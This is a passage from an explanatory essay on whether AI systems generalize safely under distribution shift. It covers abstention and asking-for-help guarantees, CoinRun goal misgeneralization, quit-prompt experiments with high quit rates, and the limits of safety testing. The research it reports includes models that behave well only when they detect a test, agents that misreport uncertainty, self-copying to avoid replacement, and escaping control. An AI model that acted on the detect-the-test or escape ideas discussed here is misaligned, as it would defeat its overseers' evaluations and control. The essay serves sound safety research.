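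That argument assumes a feature that separates cats from dogs, and no small group of pixels does that. How simple a rule is therefore depends on the choice of features, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version in which the rule depends on a few weighted combinations of the inputs, which is closer to how neural networks operate. For the rules they consider, though, their bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, rather than to its logarithm.

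So far, some available rule has been perfect, and more data could make up for a low weight ratio. With noisy labels, it can't. The limit on the deployment error becomes

(a + λ)/r + ε,

where a is the lowest error that any rule in the set achieves on the training distribution, and λ is the lowest total that a single rule achieves across both distributions. With a = 2 percent and λ = 5 percent, the limit is 7 percent plus ε if r = 1, and 70 percent plus ε if r = 0.1. Additional examples reduce only ε.

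The experiment with incomes in California and Texas illustrates the idea. Aaronson and colleagues controlled how many columns a linear classifier used by adding a penalty that pushes it to ignore some of them. The data had 711 columns, 287 of them from the features that researchers normally use for this task. The figures are averages over five random splits of the Californian data.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
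|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Most of the loss in Texas comes from the last hundred columns. A developer who chose the model with the best Californian score would have picked the one with 449 columns, which scored only 0.6 points lower in Texas than the best choice there. Using too few columns also lowers accuracy in both states. The data preparation may have contributed to the collapse, since the researchers set any column for a category found only in California to zero for every Texan.

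Aaronson and colleagues caution that the experiment does not test their theorem's condition. They compared the two states one column at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the columns in A, which can differ even if every column matches. Suppose half the people in each state are graduates and half work long hours. If the graduates work the long hours in one state and the non-graduates work them in the other, each column looks the same in both states, but the states have no combination in common. The researchers also don't know which features the correct rule uses. They found only an association between using fewer columns and doing better in Texas.

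### What the available data cannot confirm

A developer can inspect a trained model to see which features it uses, and can compare the joint distribution of those features in training and deployment without labels. These checks cover only part of the condition, because the developer still doesn't know which features the correct rule uses or whether that rule still applies in deployment. Often, no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs can answer those questions.

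*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for programs that return a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. A program for skin images might return "mole or melanoma". A reasonable target is for the list to include each condition for at least 90 percent of the patients who have it. The lists should also be short, because listing every condition for every patient would meet the target but be useless.

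The proof uses a pair of worlds that the available data cannot distinguish. Suppose that 20 percent of the images at a new clinic look unlike melanoma to the program. In the harmless world, none of these images shows melanoma, and in the dangerous world, all of them do. In both worlds, a further 5 percent of the clinic's images show melanoma that the program recognizes easily. The labelled training data and the clinic's unlabelled images are the same in both worlds.

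In the dangerous world, the misleading images account for four-fifths of the melanoma cases. To list melanoma for 90 percent of all cases, the program has to list it for at least 87.5 percent of the misleading images, even if it lists it for every easy case. Nothing in the program's information distinguishes the two worlds, so it has to do the same in the harmless world. There, 17.5 percent of all the clinic's patients would have melanoma on their lists needlessly.

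This rules out short, reliable lists only if the relation between training and deployment is completely unrestricted. Assuming covariate shift or label shift would exclude one of the two worlds and could make a guarantee possible. Han and colleagues also set the program's thresholds from training data alone and tested them under real shifts. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class. The table shows how often the list included the correct answer when the target was 90 percent.

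| Shift | All cases, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Small photos, added corruption | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |
| Human actions, new data set and sensor | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

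Separate thresholds work if the program's scores for each class behave as they did in training. They rescued the worst class when the images changed from clip art to photographs, but did not help with the new sensor. When the images changed from sketches to photographs, they helped the worst class but nearly tripled the average length of the lists and lowered the average for the weakest tenth of classes. Han and colleagues report that the training thresholds did not indicate which of these results to expect.

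Labelled examples from deployment can replace the missing assumption, but many may be needed. For 60 classes, a target of 90 percent and overall confidence of 95 percent, one method needs 74 per class, or 4,440 in all, before it can rule out any answer in every class. With 79 per class, its lists of possible answers were still 4.4 times as long as those of an ordinary method without that joint guarantee.

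Checks that don't use labels for the new cases can still be useful. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models pretrained on tabular data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch of cases while staying right on some labelled cases from the original setting. This is easier when the new batch differs from the old cases, so the monitor raises an alarm if the retraining succeeds unusually easily. On harmful shifts across 14 data sets, it did at least as well as 15 alternatives.

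Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the signal appears under sufficiently extreme shifts, but the condition in their proof held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. The effect the proof relies on still appeared on nine of the ten. The monitor thus performs better than its guarantee requires, which is common in machine learning. But however much it improved, it could not distinguish two worlds with the same inputs, because any monitor without labels raises the alarm equally often in both.

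### Ordinary science or the whole burden

On one reading, relying on assumptions is a normal part of science. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge assumes that the next batch of steel will resemble the tested batch, and a pollster assumes that the people who answered were a random sample. People still treat their calculations as informative. Once an assumption is stated, people can also check it by monitoring ten features, comparing the weight ratio with what the bound requires, or asking how the hospitals came to be in the data. Han and colleagues recommend that a developer first state the assumed relation, then check whether it determines what the guarantee needs, and collect deployment labels if it does not.

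A sceptic can reply that the assumption contains all the difficulty of distribution shift. In the theorem about few features, the step from training to deployment takes one line because the condition already states that nothing relevant changes. That condition refers to the features of a correct rule, and nobody knows that rule. The objection is even stronger for the noisy version, because λ includes an error rate on the deployment distribution, which is the sort of quantity the developer wanted to limit.

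The sceptic is right that the difficulty has moved into the assumption, but this can be very useful when the assumption is easier to judge than the conclusion. An economist who has never seen the income model can say a lot about whether schooling, occupation and working hours combine in Texas much as they do in California, and whether workers with the same combination earn similar pay in both states. A dermatologist can say whether melanoma looks the same at the new clinic. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody can list the features that determine a good answer or describe the population from which next year's requests will come, so an assumption about them is about as hard to defend as a direct promise that the assistant will do well.

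## What to do when no assumption can be defended

A developer who cannot defend any assumption about the shift can still change the task by letting the learner decline a case or ask someone for the right answer. The proof for the indistinguishable pair then no longer applies, and researchers have proved guarantees for both options. These guarantees still rest on assumptions, but they allow deployment inputs to differ far more from training inputs than the overlap assumption does. In exchange, the learner leaves some cases unanswered or takes up a supervisor's time.

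### Declining some cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the deployment inputs come from any distribution at all. The learner has n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment cases. It produces a rule h, together with a set of inputs on which it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose h by standard training.
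2. Look for another available rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment cases, counting only cases not yet declined.
3. If such a rule exists, decline every input on which it disagrees with h, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Rejectron searches for other rules that fit the training data but give different answers on the test data. If the red-pixel classifier could have learned the reversing rule, Rejectron finds that rule and declines to classify any of the yellow-pixel photos.

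The proof assumes that the correct rule is one of the available rules, so h fits every training example and agrees with the correct rule on all of them. If h's errors on the cases it still answers made up more than a share ε of all deployment cases, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

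The guarantee extends to future cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers wrongly on at most a share 2ε* of deployment cases and declines at most a share ε* of cases from the training distribution, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the available rules. The table takes d = 10 and δ = 5 percent.

| Training examples, and as many unlabelled deployment cases | Limit on wrong answers in deployment | Limit on declined cases from the training distribution |
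|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.3% | 1.2% |

No such limit can hold for the share of deployment cases that the learner declines, because sometimes it should decline nearly all of them. But the theory does limit refusals on inputs that are at most ten times as common in deployment as in training. With ten million examples, refusals on these inputs make up at most 12 percent of all deployment cases. The learner can therefore answer most cases where there is good overlap and decline elsewhere, without the developer having to know in advance where the overlap is good.

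The limit on wrong answers is a share of all cases, including those the learner declines to answer. If the learner declines 90 percent of cases, a limit of 2.3 percent still allows 23 percent of its answers to be wrong.

The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer for each input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that detects illegal images. If the law changes, so do the correct answers, and Rejectron cannot detect the change without deployment labels. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best available rule has an error of up to 1 percent in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of √0.01, or 10 percent.

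The learner also needs a batch of deployment cases before it decides what to decline. Each COVID-19 scan might look normal to a program trained on lung scans from before 2019, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious. Waiting for a batch is acceptable for a daily check of uploaded images, but not for a patient in an emergency room. The learner may also decline cases from some groups more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces would decline mostly dark-skinned ones, and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

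### Testing the new conditions first

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the best-fitting rule in a set, which can take impractically long even for simple kinds of rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject a whole deployment sample. Their guarantee has two parts, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

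- If the learner accepts, its error on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Without the second part, a learner could satisfy the guarantee by rejecting everything. The guarantee assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but it again requires the correct rule to belong to a known set and to stay the same in deployment. The fast algorithms also need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as independent features that each follow a bell curve.

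One of the algorithms compares the average of each feature, and of each product of up to k features, across the two samples. If any of these averages differ noticeably, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses that to predict. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so if the averages match, two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are also close in deployment. The number of averages to compute grows quickly with k. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 for k = 2 and 4.6 million for k = 4.

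The second part of the guarantee is weak because it lets a learner reject a hospital whose patients are only slightly older. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept whenever every event's probability differs between the two input distributions by at most a chosen amount.

When no available rule is perfect, the limit on error again includes λ, the lowest total error of a single rule across both distributions. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers the limit from λ + a + ε to λ + ε, where a is again the best available rule's error on the training distribution. If nothing has shifted and the best rule has 5 percent error, the limit falls from 15 percent plus ε to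 10 percent plus ε. But Stavropoulos notes that λ generally can't be estimated without labels from deployment. If familiar-looking inputs now have different answers, λ is large, and the learner may accept with a guarantee that is true but too weak to be useful.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting a whole sample and judging each case are computationally equivalent if the training distribution can be anything, although the first sounds easier. A learner that rejects a sample has detected some difference from the training data. The method uses that difference to build a weak test for single cases, then strengthens the test by dividing the inputs into regions. The resulting learner declines to predict in regions that contain almost only deployment cases.

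The equivalence implies that whole-sample testing is hard even for linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, because researchers already knew that judging single cases is hard for these rules. An efficient method would also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues showed that if the learner may first request the correct answers to training inputs it chooses, it can learn linear rules efficiently for any pair of input distributions, declining the cases it cannot settle.

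### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask questions while it is in use. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each 99.9 percent safe, has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

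The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe there, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

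where L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know.

The claim that an action is about equally safe in nearby situations is an assumption about the world, and it may exclude the hard case instead of solving it. Two photos that differ in one pixel are very close by most measures of distance, so the assumption implies that the same action is about equally safe for both. This rules out a world where one pixel reverses the right action, unless the distance measure gives great weight to that pixel.

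The assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero as T grows, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With L = 1, a wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

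The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. One version measures simplicity by the VC dimension and also limits how concentrated the inputs can be. The other uses a stricter measure and puts no limit on the inputs. The agent occasionally asks the mentor at random to learn which policy the mentor follows. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown on any earlier input close to the current one. As T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero.

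It may fall very slowly, however. If n numbers describe each input, the limit on the share of steps with a question is of the order of

T^(−1/(4n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1, this falls to 10 percent after a million steps. For n = 10, it takes 10^42 steps. The algorithm may do better than its limit, but the theorem does not promise a realistic agent that soon stops needing help.

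*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions permanently change what the agent faces later. The agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help again fall to zero. Both papers measure success against the mentor's own performance, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor doesn't know what to do in the new conditions either.

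### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known test of these ideas uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They distinguish this from a failure of capability because the agent still jumped and dodged well. It is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

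The goals "get the coin" and "reach the wall" are indistinguishable in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that such ambiguity may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but does not establish how often this happens.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin's position varied within the last 20 percent of the level during training, the agent later found coins placed anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Selecting training levels, instead of drawing them at random, increased the share of levels in which the two goals require different behavior, and in some cases reduced misgeneralization. Both remedies need some such levels in training, and a developer who hasn't thought of the ambiguity may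 not include any.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the agent could ask for help instead. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in varying places. In one group of methods, the first agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its score, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came earlier. Methods that asked when an observation looked unusual did only about as well as asking at random.

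To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to request help, using levels with the coin moved, which gave the programs information a developer would normally lack. The program that received the screen image requested help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program that received only the first agent's internal state requested help on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin visible and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. The internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so no detector that relied on it could register that the coin had moved.

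In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor, once asked, takes over for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. One asks when the agent's confidence in its preferred action falls below a threshold, and the other asks with a fixed probability at each step. Under the second method, the agent is more likely to have asked the longer it spends in a level. With a 1 percent chance per step, it has asked in 39 percent of levels that last 50 steps and in 87 percent of those that last 200. More sophisticated detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

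Plaut points out that waiting works here only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were to delete files or give a drug, help that arrived after a long delay would often be too late. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor always answers before the agent acts. In practice, people are slow to answer, so Plaut recommends that the agent take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives, which is easier to arrange for a chatbot than for a car on a motorway.

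### Limits on detecting novelty

Better detectors, which the CoinRun results might seem to call for, are subject to their own impossibility theorems. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) cites a 2022 result by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs under all possible distributions. Like generalization, detection requires an assumption, either some known relation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs or a restricted set of candidate rules.

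Jaziri and colleagues also discuss the many detectors that reduce each input to a single score. Except in trivial cases, other input distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores as the training distribution, and the detector flags these no more often than it flags familiar data. For example, a detector that measures a photo's average brightness can't detect that all the photos have been turned upside down.

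These results don't contradict the guarantee for Rejectron, which relies on a restricted set of rules and a batch of deployment cases. Rejectron also has an easier task than detecting everything new, because it can ignore changes that don't affect the predictions of any rule that fits the training data. An agent in CoinRun would benefit from the same approach, since it mainly needs to detect when reaching the coin and reaching the wall require different actions. But that comparison requires both candidate goals to be supplied, and the agent's internal state apparently lacked one of them.

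### Permission to quit

For a language-model agent that uses email, bank accounts or door locks, nobody can write a suitable set of rules, and a mentor may not be available. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of caution, stopping, in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions, such as a request to let a delivery person into a house when several people had similar names and the request didn't specify which one. A language model simulated the tools, and a language model also scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

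Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.007. A stronger prompt required them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table compares this stronger prompt with the original, which did not mention quitting.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the stronger prompt |
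|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The small average loss of helpfulness combines two different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight versions gained much less safety and became slightly more helpful, and most of them rarely quit. Helpfulness also started at around 1 out of 3 for most models, so quitting could not lower it much. All the tasks were designed to be risky, so the study does not show how often the same prompt would make a model quit ordinary work, where a 72 percent quit rate would soon drive users away. Still, the change adds only one paragraph of text, and a developer can measure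 its effect on ordinary tasks before adopting it.

The experiment also tests whether a model notices gaps in its instructions, which is narrower than recognizing new conditions. A model could find those gaps by reading carefully, whereas an agent in CoinRun has no indication that its goal is ambiguous.

### Whether the system will ask

The system itself has to ask for help or quit, so a system with its own aims might do neither. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that the method is meant for training, not for catching such an agent after deployment. Developers should design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective. It then has a reason to ask, because it can learn more from the answers about what it is supposed to do.

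This is a good answer to the objection that the method assumes an agent that already shares our goals, but it does not guarantee that the agent will keep asking after a shift. "Ask when unsure" and "ask when unsure and someone is watching" lead to the same behaviour if someone is watching throughout training. Plaut himself describes the move from supervised to unsupervised conditions as a critical kind of distribution shift.

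A separate program, such as Rejectron, can decide which cases the system may handle, so that no one has to rely on the system to request help. But Rejectron's guarantee holds only if someone can supply a set of candidate rules that contains the correct one.

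## Whether the theorems limit predictions about advanced AI

Plaut uses a coffee-making robot to argue that training data alone cannot determine how a system should act in new conditions. During training, the kitchen counter holds only mugs and ingredients, but in use the robot finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three answers equally well. Plaut grants that a developer could add vases to the training data, but thinks nobody can cover every situation a general-purpose robot might meet, partly because the world keeps changing.

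The example is less convincing for a robot built on a large language model, which was trained on many accounts of people upset about broken vases. The robot could probably predict what its owner would say. But coffee training on a clear counter would not show whether the robot acts on that prediction when going around the vase takes longer, because "make coffee" and "make coffee without breaking things the owner values" require the same movements there.

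An argument from examples like this to a conclusion about advanced AI has four steps:

1. Training and testing cover only some of the situations a system will meet.
2. Several policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, fit everything in training and testing but differ elsewhere.
3. Passing the tests therefore does not prove that the system will behave well elsewhere.
4. The system will therefore probably behave badly elsewhere.

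Hardly anyone disputes that tests are incomplete. The theorems support the conclusion that tests alone cannot prove an AI system will behave well under distribution shift, but predicting that it will behave badly requires separate evidence.

### What passing a test establishes

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the reasoning directly to AI safety tests. An evaluator observes a system in a finite set of interactions. The system may also receive a signal z, which is any information correlated with being under test, such as the style of the prompts. The theorem has three conditions:

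- The evaluator sees behaviour only in the finite set of test interactions.
- Some of the possible policies can respond to z.
- Two policies, θ and θ′, behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere.

Under these conditions, no such test can tell θ from θ′. The proof is the same as for the indistinguishable pair, with two policies instead of two worlds. Whatever the value of z, both policies are equally likely to give each response in the tests, so every test transcript is equally probable under both.

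The theorem depends mainly on the condition that θ and θ′ exist. This is easy to accept for a large network, which can represent a huge variety of policies, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce θ′. Santos-Grueiro notes that the theorem also depends on having no inductive bias or other constraint that fixes behaviour outside the tests, and does not present it as a universal impossibility result.

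The signal limits what more testing can achieve. Each new test situation would otherwise rule out the policies that misbehave there, but a policy that uses z can behave well in every situation when z indicates a test and badly in the same situations when it does not. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half the deployment layouts. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. The tests cannot distinguish the three. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model whose compliance depended on explicit signs of a test, so policies of this kind can exist in practice.

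Making tests resemble deployment more closely reduces the problem. Suppose a system sees an even mix of test and deployment cases, and let I be the information, in nats, that its observations carry about which kind it is seeing. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any type of action can differ between testing and deployment by at most √(2I). If the observations amount to a hint that is right 55 percent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points would require a hint that is right no more than 50.05 percent of the time. Realistic tests can therefore rule out large changes in behaviour much more easily than rare ones.

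### From 3,000 clean trials to deployment

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. A system with failure rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 percent, as long as deployment cases come from the same distribution as the trials.

If they don't, the limit depends on the weight ratio, which caps how much more common an event can be in deployment than in testing. The table also assumes that the system responds to a given case the same way in both.

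| How many times more common failure cases can be in deployment | Upper limit on the deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| No more common | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 1% |
| 100 times | 10% |
| 1,000 times | No useful limit |
| Any number of times | No limit |

If failures can be 100 times more common, it takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit back to 0.1 percent. Even the limit in the top row allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day.

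The trials also have to be independent, but test prompts often are not, because their writers produce many variants of one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a standard correction. If 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 880 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 0.34 percent.

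The same paper calculates how much a test with no failures should shift belief between two hypotheses, a given failure rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, it multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds when the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. Tests are therefore quite informative about common failures but nearly useless for showing that very rare ones are absent.

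Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 percent. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign raises the odds only 1.5 times. Testers therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against each kind of model. They can estimate the success rate for unsafe models by attacking one that they know has the dangerous capability, but that estimate will be too high if the new model is better at recognizing tests.

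None of this bounds failures in deployment without an assumption linking the test and deployment distributions, and some evidence suggests the link is weak. The prompts in AdvBench and in HarmBench, another test set, are about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. But those queries come from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble real attacks.

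*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines a larger gap, between questionnaire-style safety tests and the situations agents face. Many safety tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. A test might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would have to infer the coming replacement from a stream of chat messages, emails and files, and could act through its tools. Applying the questionnaire result to the agent requires assuming that a model's answers about described situations predict its actions in real ones, and that its behaviour in some real situations predicts its behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the first assumption strong and unsubstantiated, but accept that whether it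 holds is an open empirical question. If none of the agent's inputs looks like a questionnaire, the last row of the table applies, and any confidence in the prediction has to come from evidence that questionnaire answers and agent behaviour correlate.

### Reasons for more concern about advanced AI

All of this applies to both spam filters and very capable agents, but a spam filter's users can notice its mistakes and correct them. Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the central difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody can safely and directly test the case that matters. To find out whether a system would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control, someone has to give it one, and if the system takes it and succeeds, people may not be able to try again.

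This greatly raises the standard of evidence. Suppose a system will have 10,000 opportunities to cause irreparable harm, and its developer wants a 99 percent chance that it never does. The failure rate per opportunity then can't exceed about one in a million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million trials without a failure, even if the trials came from the deployment distribution.

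New abilities also create situations that no earlier test could include. We can't test whether a system would refrain from breaking into a server if it isn't yet able to break in. Once it is able, it may face that choice every day even though the choice never came up in training, and the weight ratio for those cases is 0.

Finally, an agent that searches for good plans changes which cases occur. Suppose a planner picks the plan that a scoring program rates highest. One plan in 10,000 is harmful, but the program mistakenly rates these plans above all others. A planner that considers 10 plans will pick a harmful one about 0.1 percent of the time, while one that considers 100,000 will do so more than 99.99 percent of the time. The scoring program makes the same mistakes in both cases. Testing it on randomly chosen plans would have suggested that such errors hardly matter.

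Even sceptics such as Belrose and Pope (2024) accept a version of this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they imagine a hospital planner that uses a learned predictor to choose the surgical plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a very wide search to find absurd plans, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. But they see no reason why it would find a plan to blackmail the administrators, because such a plan would lack the features that the predictor learned to associate with safety. So a wide search can make failures common without making them resemble attempts to gain power. The kind of failure to expect depends on what the system has learned, which the theorems do not determine.

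### Whether alignment generalizes as far as capability

An AI system that became incompetent in new conditions would usually be less dangerous than one that stayed competent but stopped following its developers' intentions. The main argument for expecting the second outcome comes from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not.

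Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and this gave humans hunger and a desire for sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their overall aim, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks that a system trained to accept being shut down in many video games might similarly do so reliably, then stop once it can reason about what it would lose by being shut down.

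Soares attributes the difference between abilities and aims to the feedback a system gets on each. A system learns the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, because reasoning errors cause failure in all of them. But accurate reasoning can serve almost any objective, so nothing comparable pushes the system toward the objective its developers want. He adds that most objectives give a capable system a reason to resist being shut down, which works against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.

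This account of how a system's abilities could carry over to new situations without its intended aims is plausible, but it relies heavily on one historical example, human evolution. One commenter on the essay asks why a system could not become very good at science well before it becomes good at pursuing goals coherently. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy. In a passage quoted in a response to his essay, he argues that the likely routes to rapid gains in ability allow experiments along the way, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to carry over. Developers can also keep training a system's behaviour as its abilities grow, whereas evolution had no mechanism for anticipating contraception or adjusting for it.

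Steven Byrnes takes a position between these two. His review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the case from evolution but argues that the analogy is not a good one. His own concern is autonomous learning, in which a system keeps developing new ideas and discarding bad ones without human help. A robust motive to be obedient can guide such a system in a wide range of situations, but Byrnes asks whether the motive would survive after the system had repeatedly changed its own concepts and options. Both sides can agree that a robust motive would generalize and still disagree about whether training produces one.

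The theorems can't support Soares's side of this dispute, because they apply equally to skill and good behaviour. For any set of tests, there are policies that pass and then become harmful, and others that pass and then become incompetent. If the existence of such policies were a reason to expect bad behaviour, it would be an equally good reason to expect incompetence, yet abilities often do generalize. Soares therefore needs his separate claim about feedback, which has to be judged by evidence about training.

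The theorems also apply to people. A new pharmacist has passed a finite number of exams, which do not prove what the pharmacist will do when working alone with an unfamiliar drug. Patients accept this, so the lack of a proof is not enough reason to reject an AI system. But the comparison does not justify trusting the system as much as a pharmacist. Examiners have long experience of how people with similar training behave when their circumstances change, and a new kind of AI system has no such history. Thousands of copies of the system can also make the same mistake at once, while one bad pharmacist can harm only so many patients before somebody notices.

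### Counting the possible policies

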